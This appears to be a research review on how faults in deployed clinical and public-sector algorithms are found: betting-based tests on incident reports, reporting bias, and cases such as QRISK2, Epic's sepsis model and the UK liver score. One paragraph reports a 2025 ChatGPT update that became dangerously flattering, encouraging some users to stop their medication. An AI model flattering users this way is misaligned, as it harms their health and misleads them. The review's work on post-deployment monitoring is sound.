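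One version of the test works like a series of bets. For simplicity, this example sets β to 1. Each hospital in the invented example accounts for 2% of uses. The analyst starts with a notional $1 for each hospital and bets that the next report will come from it, at odds that would be fair if it sent 2% of reports. At the largest stake the method allows, the balance is multiplied by 1.98 if the report comes from that hospital and by 0.98 if it doesn't. If the hospital sends 2% of reports or fewer, the analyst cannot expect to make money. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the balance will ever reach $1,000 to one in 1,000, however often the analyst checks it.

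The failing hospital sends about 7.5% of the reports, so its balance tends to grow. It would reach $1,000 after about eight months and roughly 210 reports across all hospitals. By then, the failing hospital would have had about 320 errors. With β at 2, it would take around 20 months and 800 errors. The actual method starts with no stake and adjusts it after each report, so reaching $1,000 may take somewhat longer.

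The $1,000 target already accounts for testing 50 hospitals. As in the simpler example, the analyst divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of groups (the Bonferroni correction). This often makes it much harder to detect anything, but here it requires only modestly more reports because winning bets compound. Testing 5,000 groups instead of 50 would raise the target a hundredfold, to $100,000, but reaching it would take only about two thirds more reports.

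The test will still tend to detect harm to a small group later than harm of the same degree to a larger one. The method also compares groups only with each other. If an update made a tool worse at all 50 hospitals at once, reports would rise everywhere but each hospital's share would stay the same, so no hospital would stand out. Grouping reports by software version could reveal the fault if some hospitals had not yet installed the update.

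### When reports are evidence of harm

An alarm shows only that a group is over-represented in the reports. To conclude that the system harms people in that group more often, the analyst has to assume something about how readily they report.

Suppose the group files at most *k* times as many reports per harmful event as the population does on average. If it sends at least β times its share of reports, its rate of harm must be at least β/*k* times the average. The failing hospital in the example sends almost 3.8 times its share. If its staff might be up to twice as ready to report as average, its error rate must be at least 1.9 times the average. If they might be up to four times as ready, the reports no longer show that its error rate is above average.

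Estimating the error rate takes more information. Let *t* be how often people in the group report when harm has occurred and *f* how often they report when it has not, each divided by the average reporting rate across all uses. If *t* is larger than *f*, the group's rate of harm is at least (β − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). In the example, nobody files a false report, so *f* is zero. Staff report 5% of errors and the average is 0.053 reports per 100 uses, so *t* is about 94. Dividing the β of 3.8 by 94 gives 4%, the true error rate. A real hospital could not do this calculation because it would not know what share of errors its staff report.

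These conditions protect against blaming a hospital just because its staff report a lot. They don't help detect failures when a hospital or patient group reports too little, so the lack of an alarm is not evidence of safety.

### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set β at 2 and allowed a 10% overall risk of a false alarm. When they replayed the reports in their original order, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. With β at 3, the test needed 80 reports for the men and 302 for the boys.

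Later studies confirmed that both groups had a raised risk. But the researchers knew, with hindsight, to look for myocarditis. Young men are also more prone to myocarditis without a vaccine, and the test doesn't account for this because it compares their share of reports only with their share of vaccinations. A hospital that treats unusually difficult cases could similarly set off an alarm, even if the AI tool was working as well there as it could.

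The second trial used real mortgage applications made to three large American lenders in 2019, but simulated the reports. Harm meant being refused a mortgage despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The trial divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Because the researchers knew each applicant's finances, they could check whether the first group to trigger an alarm had suffered this harm more often than average.

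They simulated three patterns of reporting. In the most helpful pattern, the share of refused applicants who complained fell from 90% of those with healthy finances to 10% of those in the worst financial position. In the least helpful, these percentages were reversed. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports. Relative risk is how often the first flagged group suffered the harm, compared with the average for all applicants.

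| Who complained | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mainly people with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The groups the test flagged had generally suffered more harm, even when most complaints came from people with weak finances. When reporting was less helpful, the test raised alarms sooner but tended to flag less severely harmed groups. A quicker test that relied on an approximation could perform very poorly. With β at 1.6 and the least helpful reporting, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

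The number of reports is a bigger obstacle for health care. A tool that generated 25 reports a month would take about two years to accumulate 638 and more than 50 years to accumulate 16,425. A fault that quadruples errors at one hospital should be easier to detect than the differences between these mortgage applicants. A fault that raises errors by half might not show up in reports during the product's lifetime.

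### Counting how often each site uses a tool

The method requires the analyst to know each group's share of uses, because otherwise a hospital could set off an alarm merely by using the tool more. Health care often lacks this information. The FDA says device reports alone cannot establish how common a problem is, partly because the frequency of use is unknown. The public reports on AI devices also lack locations.

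A developer that runs a tool on its own servers can count uses at each hospital, but it may know little about the patients. The hospital can count uses by patients' age or language if it has recorded them, but it cannot see other hospitals' figures. Someone would have to combine the two sets of data to find out whether the tool is failing Spanish-speaking patients at one site.

Even the vaccine study had to estimate some of its counts. The public data gave vaccinations by age and by sex but not by both together, so the researchers multiplied the two shares. If men received half the vaccinations and people aged 18 to 29 received a fifth, this method would assign a tenth to men aged 18 to 29. That may be reasonable for age and sex, but it would be badly wrong for language and hospital, because Spanish-speaking patients are not spread evenly between hospitals.

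### Unequal reporting

Some hospitals report incidents more readily than others. Of the two in Sydney, auditors found fewer errors at the one with more incident reports, so ranking them by number of reports would have put them in the wrong order. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that incident reports are not an accurate way to compare hospitals.

Hospitals also disagree about what to report. In the federal study of patients discharged in 2018, staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, according to Fierce Healthcare. HHS OIG found that hospitals often used narrow definitions of harm, and recommended that federal agencies align these definitions. Until they do, a hospital may look safer than others because it defines harm more narrowly.

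Reporting can also differ between patients in the same hospital. In *Inpatient patient safety events in vulnerable populations*, Schulson, Novack and colleagues compared voluntary staff reports with an automated search of electronic records for signs of harm, across 141,877 stays at an American teaching hospital. Staff filed fewer reports about Asian and Latino patients, but the automated search found no difference in their risk. Anyone who relied on staff reports might have concluded that the hospital was safer for these patients than for others. The automated search also found an 11% higher rate of events among Black patients.

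There may be a way to estimate reporting rates without knowing the true number of problems. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) does this for problems that residents of New York and Chicago report to city agencies. The method uses duplicate reports. Once someone has reported a fallen tree, the agency knows it exists, so how quickly other people report the same tree indicates how readily people in that area report problems. The study found large differences in reporting rates between neighbourhoods, which corresponded to socioeconomic disparities.

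This would be harder in a hospital, because two people rarely report the same event. Of the 18 adverse events in the Dutch reporting systems, only one appeared in both a patient's complaint and a staff report. Duplicates would be more useful for a fault that many people see, such as an alert that misfires all day on one ward, as long as the hospital kept each report instead of merging them into one ticket.

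### Prolific reporters and coordinated campaigns

The basic version of the test treats reports as independent, but a few people may send most of them. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied feedback on an AI scribe at a large American hospital system. Of 470 physicians, 55 sent written feedback, about 467 of 50,123 consultations (0.93%). One physician sent 151 of the 467 comments.

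The researchers removed comments unrelated to safety and grouped the rest by topic. Sleep medicine made up 17% of the remaining comments, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so often. A test comparing specialties would probably have raised an alarm, whether or not the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at other specialties. The hospital could count each physician only once, but would then lose information about how often the problem occurred.

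Coordinated reports are a more serious problem when the totals are small. In the invented example, an ordinary hospital sends two or three reports in five months and ten trigger an investigation, so eight colleagues who disliked the tool could cause a false alarm by adding one report each. But a nurse who finds a real fault may also ask everyone on the ward to report it, and their reports would be useful evidence even though they were not independent. The analyst has to read the reports to distinguish the two cases.

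### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that AI systems need permanent arrangements for collecting and using reports. People affected by a particular system would describe their experiences with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time to find patterns, and some findings would trigger action. As of June 2026, its authors knew of no public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

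They contrast two American reporting systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the banks concerned, which have to respond to each one. Researchers have found worrying trends in these complaints, but the authors know of no enforcement or new law that resulted. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is used to look for side effects that are unusually common across many reports, and it has identified several. A hospital that settles each complaint about an AI tool separately works more like the bureau.

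Social media can help detect failures informally. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become dangerously flattering, for example by encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. The fault affected a huge number of people, and posts about it were entertaining. A fault that affected dialysis patients at one hospital would probably not attract as much attention.

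The proposal allows different administrators. A developer can compare sites and repair the system, but it may prefer to ignore or conceal what it finds. A hospital can change how its staff use the tool and press the developer for a repair. A regulator or charity is more independent but usually has less data. Charities also often struggle to fund such work for long. The developer, or a regulator with access to the developer's usage figures, seems best able to run the comparison needed to detect faults at a single site.

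Dai and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with uneven reporting. An administrator can treat the unadjusted reports only as leads, assume a limit on how much reporting rates vary, or seek outside information, for instance by checking a selection of reports. Checking reports would help expose false ones, but finding groups that underreport requires looking at cases nobody reported.

The authors acknowledge that people may manipulate the system or never use it, and they leave much of the solution to future research and practical trials. A button that appears after every use might encourage more people to report, although the scribe's app had a feedback option and 415 of the 470 physicians sent no written comments. The proposal also offers little protection against silent failures. The authors intend it to complement other kinds of evaluation, and note that a developer may have no obligation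 to act on the reports.

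## Have challenges exposed failures before they spread?

In most of the best-documented cases, a failure had affected thousands of people before anyone corrected it. Either the challenge came late or the people in charge did not act on an early one. Most of the systems are simple by today's standards, but newer models can have the same faults, such as wrong inputs and badly chosen targets. One of the systems follows fixed rules, and several are statistical formulas fitted to past patients' records.

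### A heart-risk calculator that was wrong for seven years

QRISK2 is a statistical formula that estimates someone's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. British family doctors (GPs) use it to help decide whom to offer statins. The software company TPP built it into SystmOne, its record system for GP practices.

In 2016 TPP announced that its version of QRISK2 had been giving some patients the wrong score. Some clinical codes were missing from the tool, and others were translated incorrectly between QRISK2 and SystmOne. The errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients at about 2,600 practices, and some went back to 2009, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016).

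Few of these patients or their doctors could have seen anything wrong. From 2014 the usual threshold for offering statins was a risk of 10%. If a patient's true risk was 11% and the calculator gave 9%, the doctor had no reason to offer the drug and the patient had nothing to dispute. The calculator went wrong only when it took the details automatically from the patient's record. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details got the right score, according to an NHS England letter in Pulse's *In full*. A GP who tried both methods on an affected patient could have found the fault in minutes, but the automatic version was meant to save typing, so GPs had little reason to try both.

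TPP identified the fault in April 2016, according to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017). It is unclear whether a doctor's complaint prompted the company to look. GP leaders said pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months, yet the calculator remained available (Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*).

The authorities acted quickly once they knew about the problem. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, heard about it on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May, according to Management in Practice. The regulator then told TPP to disable the calculator. On 9 June the MHRA (2016) announced that the fault had been fixed.

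TPP could repair the software for every practice at once, but each practice had to review its own patients. About half of practices had still not opened their lists of affected patients some time after receiving them, according to Pulse's *Half of practices haven't begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*. NHS Digital also had to trace people who had moved to practices with other software. TPP eventually agreed to pay £6.50 per affected patient, up to about £1.8 million in total, and the reviews ran until October 2017.

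The MHRA judged the overall risk to be low, and most scores had changed only slightly, so the fault probably did much less harm than might be expected from the number of patients. The limited harm may also be why the fault lasted so long.

### Two problems with the Epic sepsis model

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alert in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were far too many alerts. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient only three to four weeks earlier.

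University of Michigan IHPI quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as saying that the nurses' reports were the main motive for a study of 24 hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, so the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

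The increase in alerts that the nurses had noticed was also happening well beyond Michigan. But the study appeared 19 months after the hospital paused its alerts, too late to help anyone in the first wave. It also did not test whether the alerts were accurate. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

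The model had another weakness that predated the pandemic. Epic released it in 2018 and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, June 2021) reported an area under the curve of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan.

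The gap arose largely because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the model therefore learned partly to predict cases that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan researchers left out scores from after clinicians had recognised sepsis. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

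A nurse who notices that an alert fires too often cannot tell that its developer tested it against a generous definition. Researchers needed thousands of records to discover this. By then the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. Epic says it began work on this version in February 2021, four months before the critical study came out (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022)). If so, the study's publication did not prompt the work. Customers' complaints may have prompted it, or Epic may have been planning a replacement anyway.

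The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits at four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Yet in August 2025, four years after researchers had published the old version's weakness, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it, according to Epic, while 95 were using the new version for live predictions.

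Even the new version needs checking at each site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alert to fire at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss many more cases, and nobody would see the missing alerts. The original version also varied by site, doing worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

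### A warning three years before launch

Since March 2018, the UK has used a statistical formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to decide which adults are offered many of its donated livers. The score estimates how long each patient would live with and without the transplant and ranks patients by the difference. But the estimate covers only the next five years, as the British Liver Trust explains.

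This limit disadvantages younger adults. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for an average of three of the next five years without a transplant, and a 60-year-old for one and a half. With a transplant, each would live for about four and a half. The calculated gain is one and a half years for the younger patient and three for the older one, so the older patient gets the liver. The formula leaves out the decades the younger patient might gain after the fifth year.

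Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group made this objection through official channels in 2015, long before the formula went into use. The scheme still went ahead with the five-year limit, which the developers seem to have chosen because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

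Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, found out by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it. She learned that they could not override it and that she could not appeal. When she asked the NHS for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and used it to see how the score treated people her age. The Financial Times published her story in November 2023, eight years after the patient group's warning.

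By one later estimate, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60 (BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*). NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, says it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. There is evidence that it does, as deaths soon after joining the waiting list have fallen and death rates have evened out across age groups.

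Whether the age effect is a fault therefore depends partly on the scheme's purpose. The score does fairly well at preventing deaths on the waiting list, but the scheme's designers presented its aim as gaining as many years of life as possible, and the five-year limit defeats that aim for the patients with the most to gain. A right to challenge only factual errors would not have covered this objection.

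The score also had a much less defensible fault. It predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues report that cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years. The developers had used separate models, built from different data, for patients with and without cancer. Neither model looked wrong by itself, so finding the problem required running both on the same simulated patients.

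NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formula in October 2022, four and a half years after the launch. Five months later, clinicians described the problem in The Lancet and called for more transparency (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*). It isn't clear who spotted the problem first. Adding up the figures in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives about 690 adults with liver cancer who joined the waiting list between March 2018 and March 2022. Not all of them lost out, because hospitals could still offer them livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which the score does not allocate.

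A third problem lasted only eight days. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change altered the number of patients who appeared as candidates for a liver, and NHS Blood and Transplant removed it on 19 September. A sudden change is easier to notice than a formula that has favoured the same people from the start.

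The age limit has been much slower to change. In September 2025, during a formal review of the scheme, patient groups asked NHS Blood and Transplant to reconsider how the score weights age and to publish the calculation in a form patients could understand (PSC Support, *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response*, 2025). Late that year, ten years after the original warning, staff at NHS Blood and Transplant were still evaluating and implementing changes from the review.

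### Home-care cuts in Arkansas and Idaho

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help a disabled person on Medicaid should get at home. In January 2016 the state gave that decision to a rule-based algorithm, which grouped people by their assessed needs. Of the about 8,000 people in the programme, 47% lost hours. One was Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia, whose care fell from 46 hours a week to 35 (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016)).

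People noticed the cuts to their hours immediately because the aides who washed and fed them came less often. But only around 100 people, fewer than 3% of those who had lost hours, went to Legal Aid in about a year. Complaining to the state might not have achieved much anyway. The official in charge and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices—Fighting the 4,000 Cuts*.

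In late 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had not properly explained the changes to the people affected. Seven others then sued in a state court, arguing that the state had adopted the algorithm without public scrutiny (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight*, 2017). In May 2018, 28 months after the cuts began, a judge ordered the state to stop using the algorithm until it had followed the proper procedure for making rules (Associated Press, 2018).

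Both rulings were about notice, not whether the algorithm worked. But the litigation forced officials to answer questions under oath, which exposed errors no patient could have found alone. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and miscalculated the hours of hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few. This failure was localised to one patient group, and to everyone affected it would have looked just like the cuts the state intended.

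Idaho used a fixed formula to set annual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Twelve people sued in 2012, after the state made deep cuts in 2011. Some had lost up to 40% of their support, and the state refused to explain the calculation because it considered the formula a trade secret (National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*). Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote in 2017 that the state had thrown out about two thirds of its historical records as unusable before devising the formula.

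In March 2014 a federal judge turned the case into a class action and restored everyone's budget to its highest level since July 2011, according to Boise State Public Radio (2014). The class had about 4,000 members, and those who had never complained got the same protection as the 12 who sued.

Neither state found a lasting replacement quickly. Arkansas adopted a different assessment, and Legal Aid soon returned to court for people such as Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia whose in-home care had been cut from 33 hours a week to 24 (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*). In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over improper cuts and promised further changes, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). Idaho was still holding public meetings about its new assessment in September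 2025 (ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025)).

The rulings also did not bind other states. Kevin De Liban, the lead lawyer in the Arkansas cases, founded TechTonic Justice in 2024. It has since joined a lawsuit accusing Nebraska of using an algorithm to cut home care for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. The complaint resembles the one in Arkansas, though the systems may differ in detail.

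### A doctor's campaign against a symptom checker

Babylon, a British company, offered a chatbot that assessed symptoms and suggested what to do. From 2017, David Watkins, an NHS cancer specialist, tested it and posted worrying results on Twitter under the name Dr Murphy. In some tests, the chatbot seemed to miss possible heart attacks.

Watkins gave his real name in February 2020, and Babylon publicly called him a troll. The company said he had run about 2,400 tests and found genuine errors in 20. That rate is a poor measure of the risk to patients because Watkins, unlike patients, was choosing symptoms to probe for weaknesses. One genuine error could also affect many people if the software gave the same advice to every user with the same symptoms.

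In December 2020 the MHRA wrote to Watkins that his concerns were valid and that it shared them, as TechCrunch reported in 2021. He had been raising them for more than three years. He had no access to patients' records or the software's code, but anyone could use the chatbot, so he could repeat his tests and show others the results. Meredith could do the same with the liver calculator.

### Patients who did not know they had been passed over

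Some people cannot challenge a decision because they don't know it was made. American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for extra help, such as more appointments and support from specialist nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for extra help if they scored in the top 3%.

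The model used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. Among patients at the cut-off for extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

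No patient received a rejection letter. Someone who scored just below the cut-off continued with ordinary care, and her doctor might not have noticed anything wrong. Even seeing her score might not have revealed a problem, because it could have been an accurate prediction of her costs. Only someone who could compare the scores of thousands of patients with their health could see the bias.

The researchers contacted the developer, which confirmed the problem in its own national data. Together they found that predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. The paper does not show how many of the developer's customers received a corrected version.

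### How the ways of finding faults compare

Across these cases, people found faults fastest when something visibly changed for them. Michigan's nurses found the fault within a few weeks, and Arkansas's patients found theirs even sooner. Faults that had been there from the start and produced plausible results took years to find. Staff at the Boston hospital likewise reported unwanted reminders almost at once but took years to notice that reminders for thyroid and lead tests were missing.

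Whether a fix spread depended more on who controlled the system than on who found the fault. TPP could correct every copy of its calculator at once. A judge could restore 4,000 people's budgets with one order, but only in Idaho. Michigan could switch off only its own alerts, and Epic's better model has reached hospitals only as they have adopted it.

A good challenge can also fail after it reaches the right people. The patient group's letter about livers was early, specific and correct about how the formula would behave, so a better complaints form would not have helped. The group needed a decision-maker with a duty to answer the objection, and perhaps to test it on simulated patients before the launch.

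Lawyers and researchers exposed more than individual patients did, mainly because court orders gave lawyers access to officials and formulas, and researchers had large sets of records. But lawsuits and studies are slow and expensive, and they tend to start only once a system is in wide use. Complaints about the WISeR pilot reached federal officials within weeks in early 2026, but they mostly exposed late decisions and blank letters, which don't take special access to find.

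### Challenges that came early enough

The clearest early challenge among these cases came in Idaho, after the settlement. The state wanted to set people's new budgets with a commercial assessment but keep the assessment's manual secret. The plaintiffs' lawyers objected before the state began setting budgets with the assessment. In 2023 a judge ruled that people needed the information to appeal, and that the state could otherwise find a different assessment (Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023)).

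This protected people in advance from secrecy rather than from a proven error. By then, 20 other states and the District of Columbia were using the same assessment.

Researchers caught another fault before it reached any patients. Some decades ago, a model for predicting complications from pneumonia learned that people with asthma were at lower risk, the opposite of what a doctor would expect. The pattern in the data was real, but only because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did better. A hospital that trusted the model might have stopped sending them there. The researchers found the fault by examining what the model had learned, so no patient or nurse had to complain.

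Many more early successes have probably never been written about. If a nurse reports a wrong unit on the second day a sepsis score is in use and an engineer corrects it that afternoon, the only record may be a closed help-desk ticket. Nobody was hurt, so there is usually no duty to tell a regulator. The developer has little reason to advertise the mistake, and a journalist has no victim to interview. Even the engineer cannot know how far the fault would have spread if the nurse had not reported it.

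The published record could be very misleading if faults that spread are more likely to become public than faults stopped early. Suppose challenges stop 90 of every 100 faults at the first hospital and the other 10 spread. If all 10 become public but only one of the 90 does, the record will contain 11 cases, and challenges will seem to have worked in just one. The record also omits faults that nobody has noticed, and including them would make challenges look worse.

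The published cases show that some failures last for years, that a correct warning can go unheeded and that a fix can exist without reaching everyone. They cannot show how often any of this happens, or that an easier way to complain would have exposed a particular fault sooner.

### Measuring whether challenges speed up detection

Researchers could test this directly by giving a random half of the hospitals using a tool an easy way to report errors, with someone assigned to read the reports, and leaving the other half with their usual arrangements. They would compare how long each group took to find faults and how many patients the faults had affected by then. Serious faults at a single hospital are rare, so the study might need many hospitals or several years. Planting harmless faults in a training version of the software would be quicker, but staff might behave differently there.

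Comparing one hospital before and after it introduces a reporting channel would be cheaper, but the results would be easier to misread. A good channel may first expose faults that have existed for years. This would raise the average age of the faults the hospital finds, making it look as if the channel had slowed detection. Researchers would have to look separately at faults that began after the channel opened, and would need an independent way to find those that staff missed.

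None of the studies behind these cases measured how much sooner a hospital with a good reporting channel finds a failure than a hospital without one. The Boston researchers measured how many alerts disappeared after a repair, and the vaccine researchers ran a statistical test on old reports to see when it would have raised an alarm. Both found that reports contain useful warnings.

| System and fault | Who noticed, and how | Time taken | Reach by then | Did the fix reach everyone? |
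|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 in SystmOne (statistical formula) | TPP, which told the NHS | About 7 years | About 2,600 practices and up to 270,000 patients | Software yes; patient reviews continued into 2017 |
| Epic sepsis model, pandemic alerts (machine learning) | Nurses, who told their hospital | Weeks | Alerts rose across 24 hospitals studied | No, Michigan paused only its own |
| Epic sepsis model, poor accuracy (machine learning) | Researchers, in a published test | About 3 years | Hundreds of hospitals | No, over 100 organisations had the old version in August 2025 |
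| UK liver score, age (statistical formula) | A patient group, in official feedback | 3 years before launch | Nobody yet | No, changes still under evaluation in late 2025 |
| UK liver score, cancer (statistical formula) | Unclear; clinicians later published it | Corrected after 4.5 years | About 690 cancer patients listed by March 2022 | Yes, for later offers |
| Arkansas home care (rule-based) | Patients and lawyers, in court | Noticed at once; stopped after 28 months | About 3,800 people with fewer hours | Within the state, but further disputed cuts followed |
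| Idaho budgets (fixed formula) | Patients and lawyers, in court | Cuts in 2011; halted in 2014 | About 4,000 people in the class | Within the state; replacement unfinished in 2025 |
| Babylon symptom checker | A doctor, on social media | Regulator agreed after more than 3 years | Unknown | Unclear |
| Scores for extra care (machine learning) | Researchers, from patient records | Published in 2019, using data from 2013 to 2015 | Unknown; similar tools covered about 200 million Americans a year | Unclear |

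## What do monitoring and audits find that challenges miss?

A simple test could have exposed the QRISK2 fault years before anyone had reason to complain about it. Without waiting for a complaint, a hospital can test a tool on its own patients before using it, track the tool's behaviour afterwards, ask experts to check a random sample of outputs, or compare its results with other hospitals'. These methods can find many faults that people at the point of care cannot see, but they miss some that a single nurse using the tool would catch.

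### Testing on local patients before use

The simplest local test is to run the model on past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. This is quick, but the test data may be tidier than the live feed. In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients, but staff cannot see its outputs. According to *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, such a trial can show whether data arrive in time, how many alerts staff would get and how accurate the predictions are.

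Epic's new sepsis model needs very different alert thresholds at Michigan and Emory, which shows why local tests are useful. Not every model needs so much adjustment. In *Before Sepsis Strikes*, one surgical model, PERISCOPE, improved when researchers adapted it to local data, while another, GloSSI, stayed fairly stable at new sites.

Skilled staff and access to data are probably the main costs of monitoring and audits, though there seem to be few published figures. In interviews with 27 American health care leaders in May and June 2026, 11 named shortages of resources, money, time or talent as a main obstacle to their AI plans. Only 44% had a dedicated environment for testing AI, according to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*. Almost all those using outside AI tools said they evaluated them, but for some this meant only checking whether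 the workflow worked.

A test before launch cannot find a fault that arises later. A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the output, so it would not have revealed the danger of the fluids protocol that Adam Hart refused to follow. A test also checks only the target that someone has chosen, so the program that selected patients for extra help might have passed a test of how well it predicted their costs.

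### How many hospitals test AI on their own patients

The latest published national figures come from a 2024 survey of American hospitals, which ONC analysed. They cover hospitals that use predictive AI.

| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

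Very few hospitals said that they did no checks. Most of those that didn't report a check answered "don't know", even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

The figures probably overstate how many hospitals could find a failure at their own site. The questionnaire from AHA (2025) asks about evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system". If a group of 20 hospitals tested a model only at its main site, all 20 could truthfully answer yes. Small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to report local tests of accuracy and bias.

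Some sources give lower figures. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that 61% of hospitals using predictive models evaluated accuracy locally and 44% assessed bias. These figures are from the 2023 survey and seem to include only hospitals that tested most or all of their models.

The 2025 survey also included questions about tests of generative AI, but the answers do not seem to have been published, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many hospitals have tested these tools on local patients. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used the same survey to study adoption and found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the 2024 share.

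### Tracking inputs and outputs over time

Software can record a model's inputs and outputs and alert staff when either leaves its usual range. It can also track accuracy, but only after the hospital learns what happened to each patient. Even then, the outcome may be misleading. For example, a useful sepsis alert may look like a false alarm if it leads a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis.

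Checks on inputs avoid that problem. In the lactate example, the ward's average reading would rise about ninefold as soon as the new analyser came into use. But if the ward produced only 1% of the hospital's lactate results, the hospital-wide average would rise by about 8%, which might not trigger an alarm. To catch the error, the hospital would have to track each ward or analyser separately.

Mayo Clinic's review of about 1,500 alerts, published in August 2025, is an example of tracking, although its alerts were not machine-learning predictions. Al Wahsh and colleagues looked for sharp changes in how often alerts appeared, including doublings, and sorted the alerts by hospital, department and type of user. That led them to the surge in isolation alerts at one location. At the peak, that alert accounted for almost 10% of overrides.

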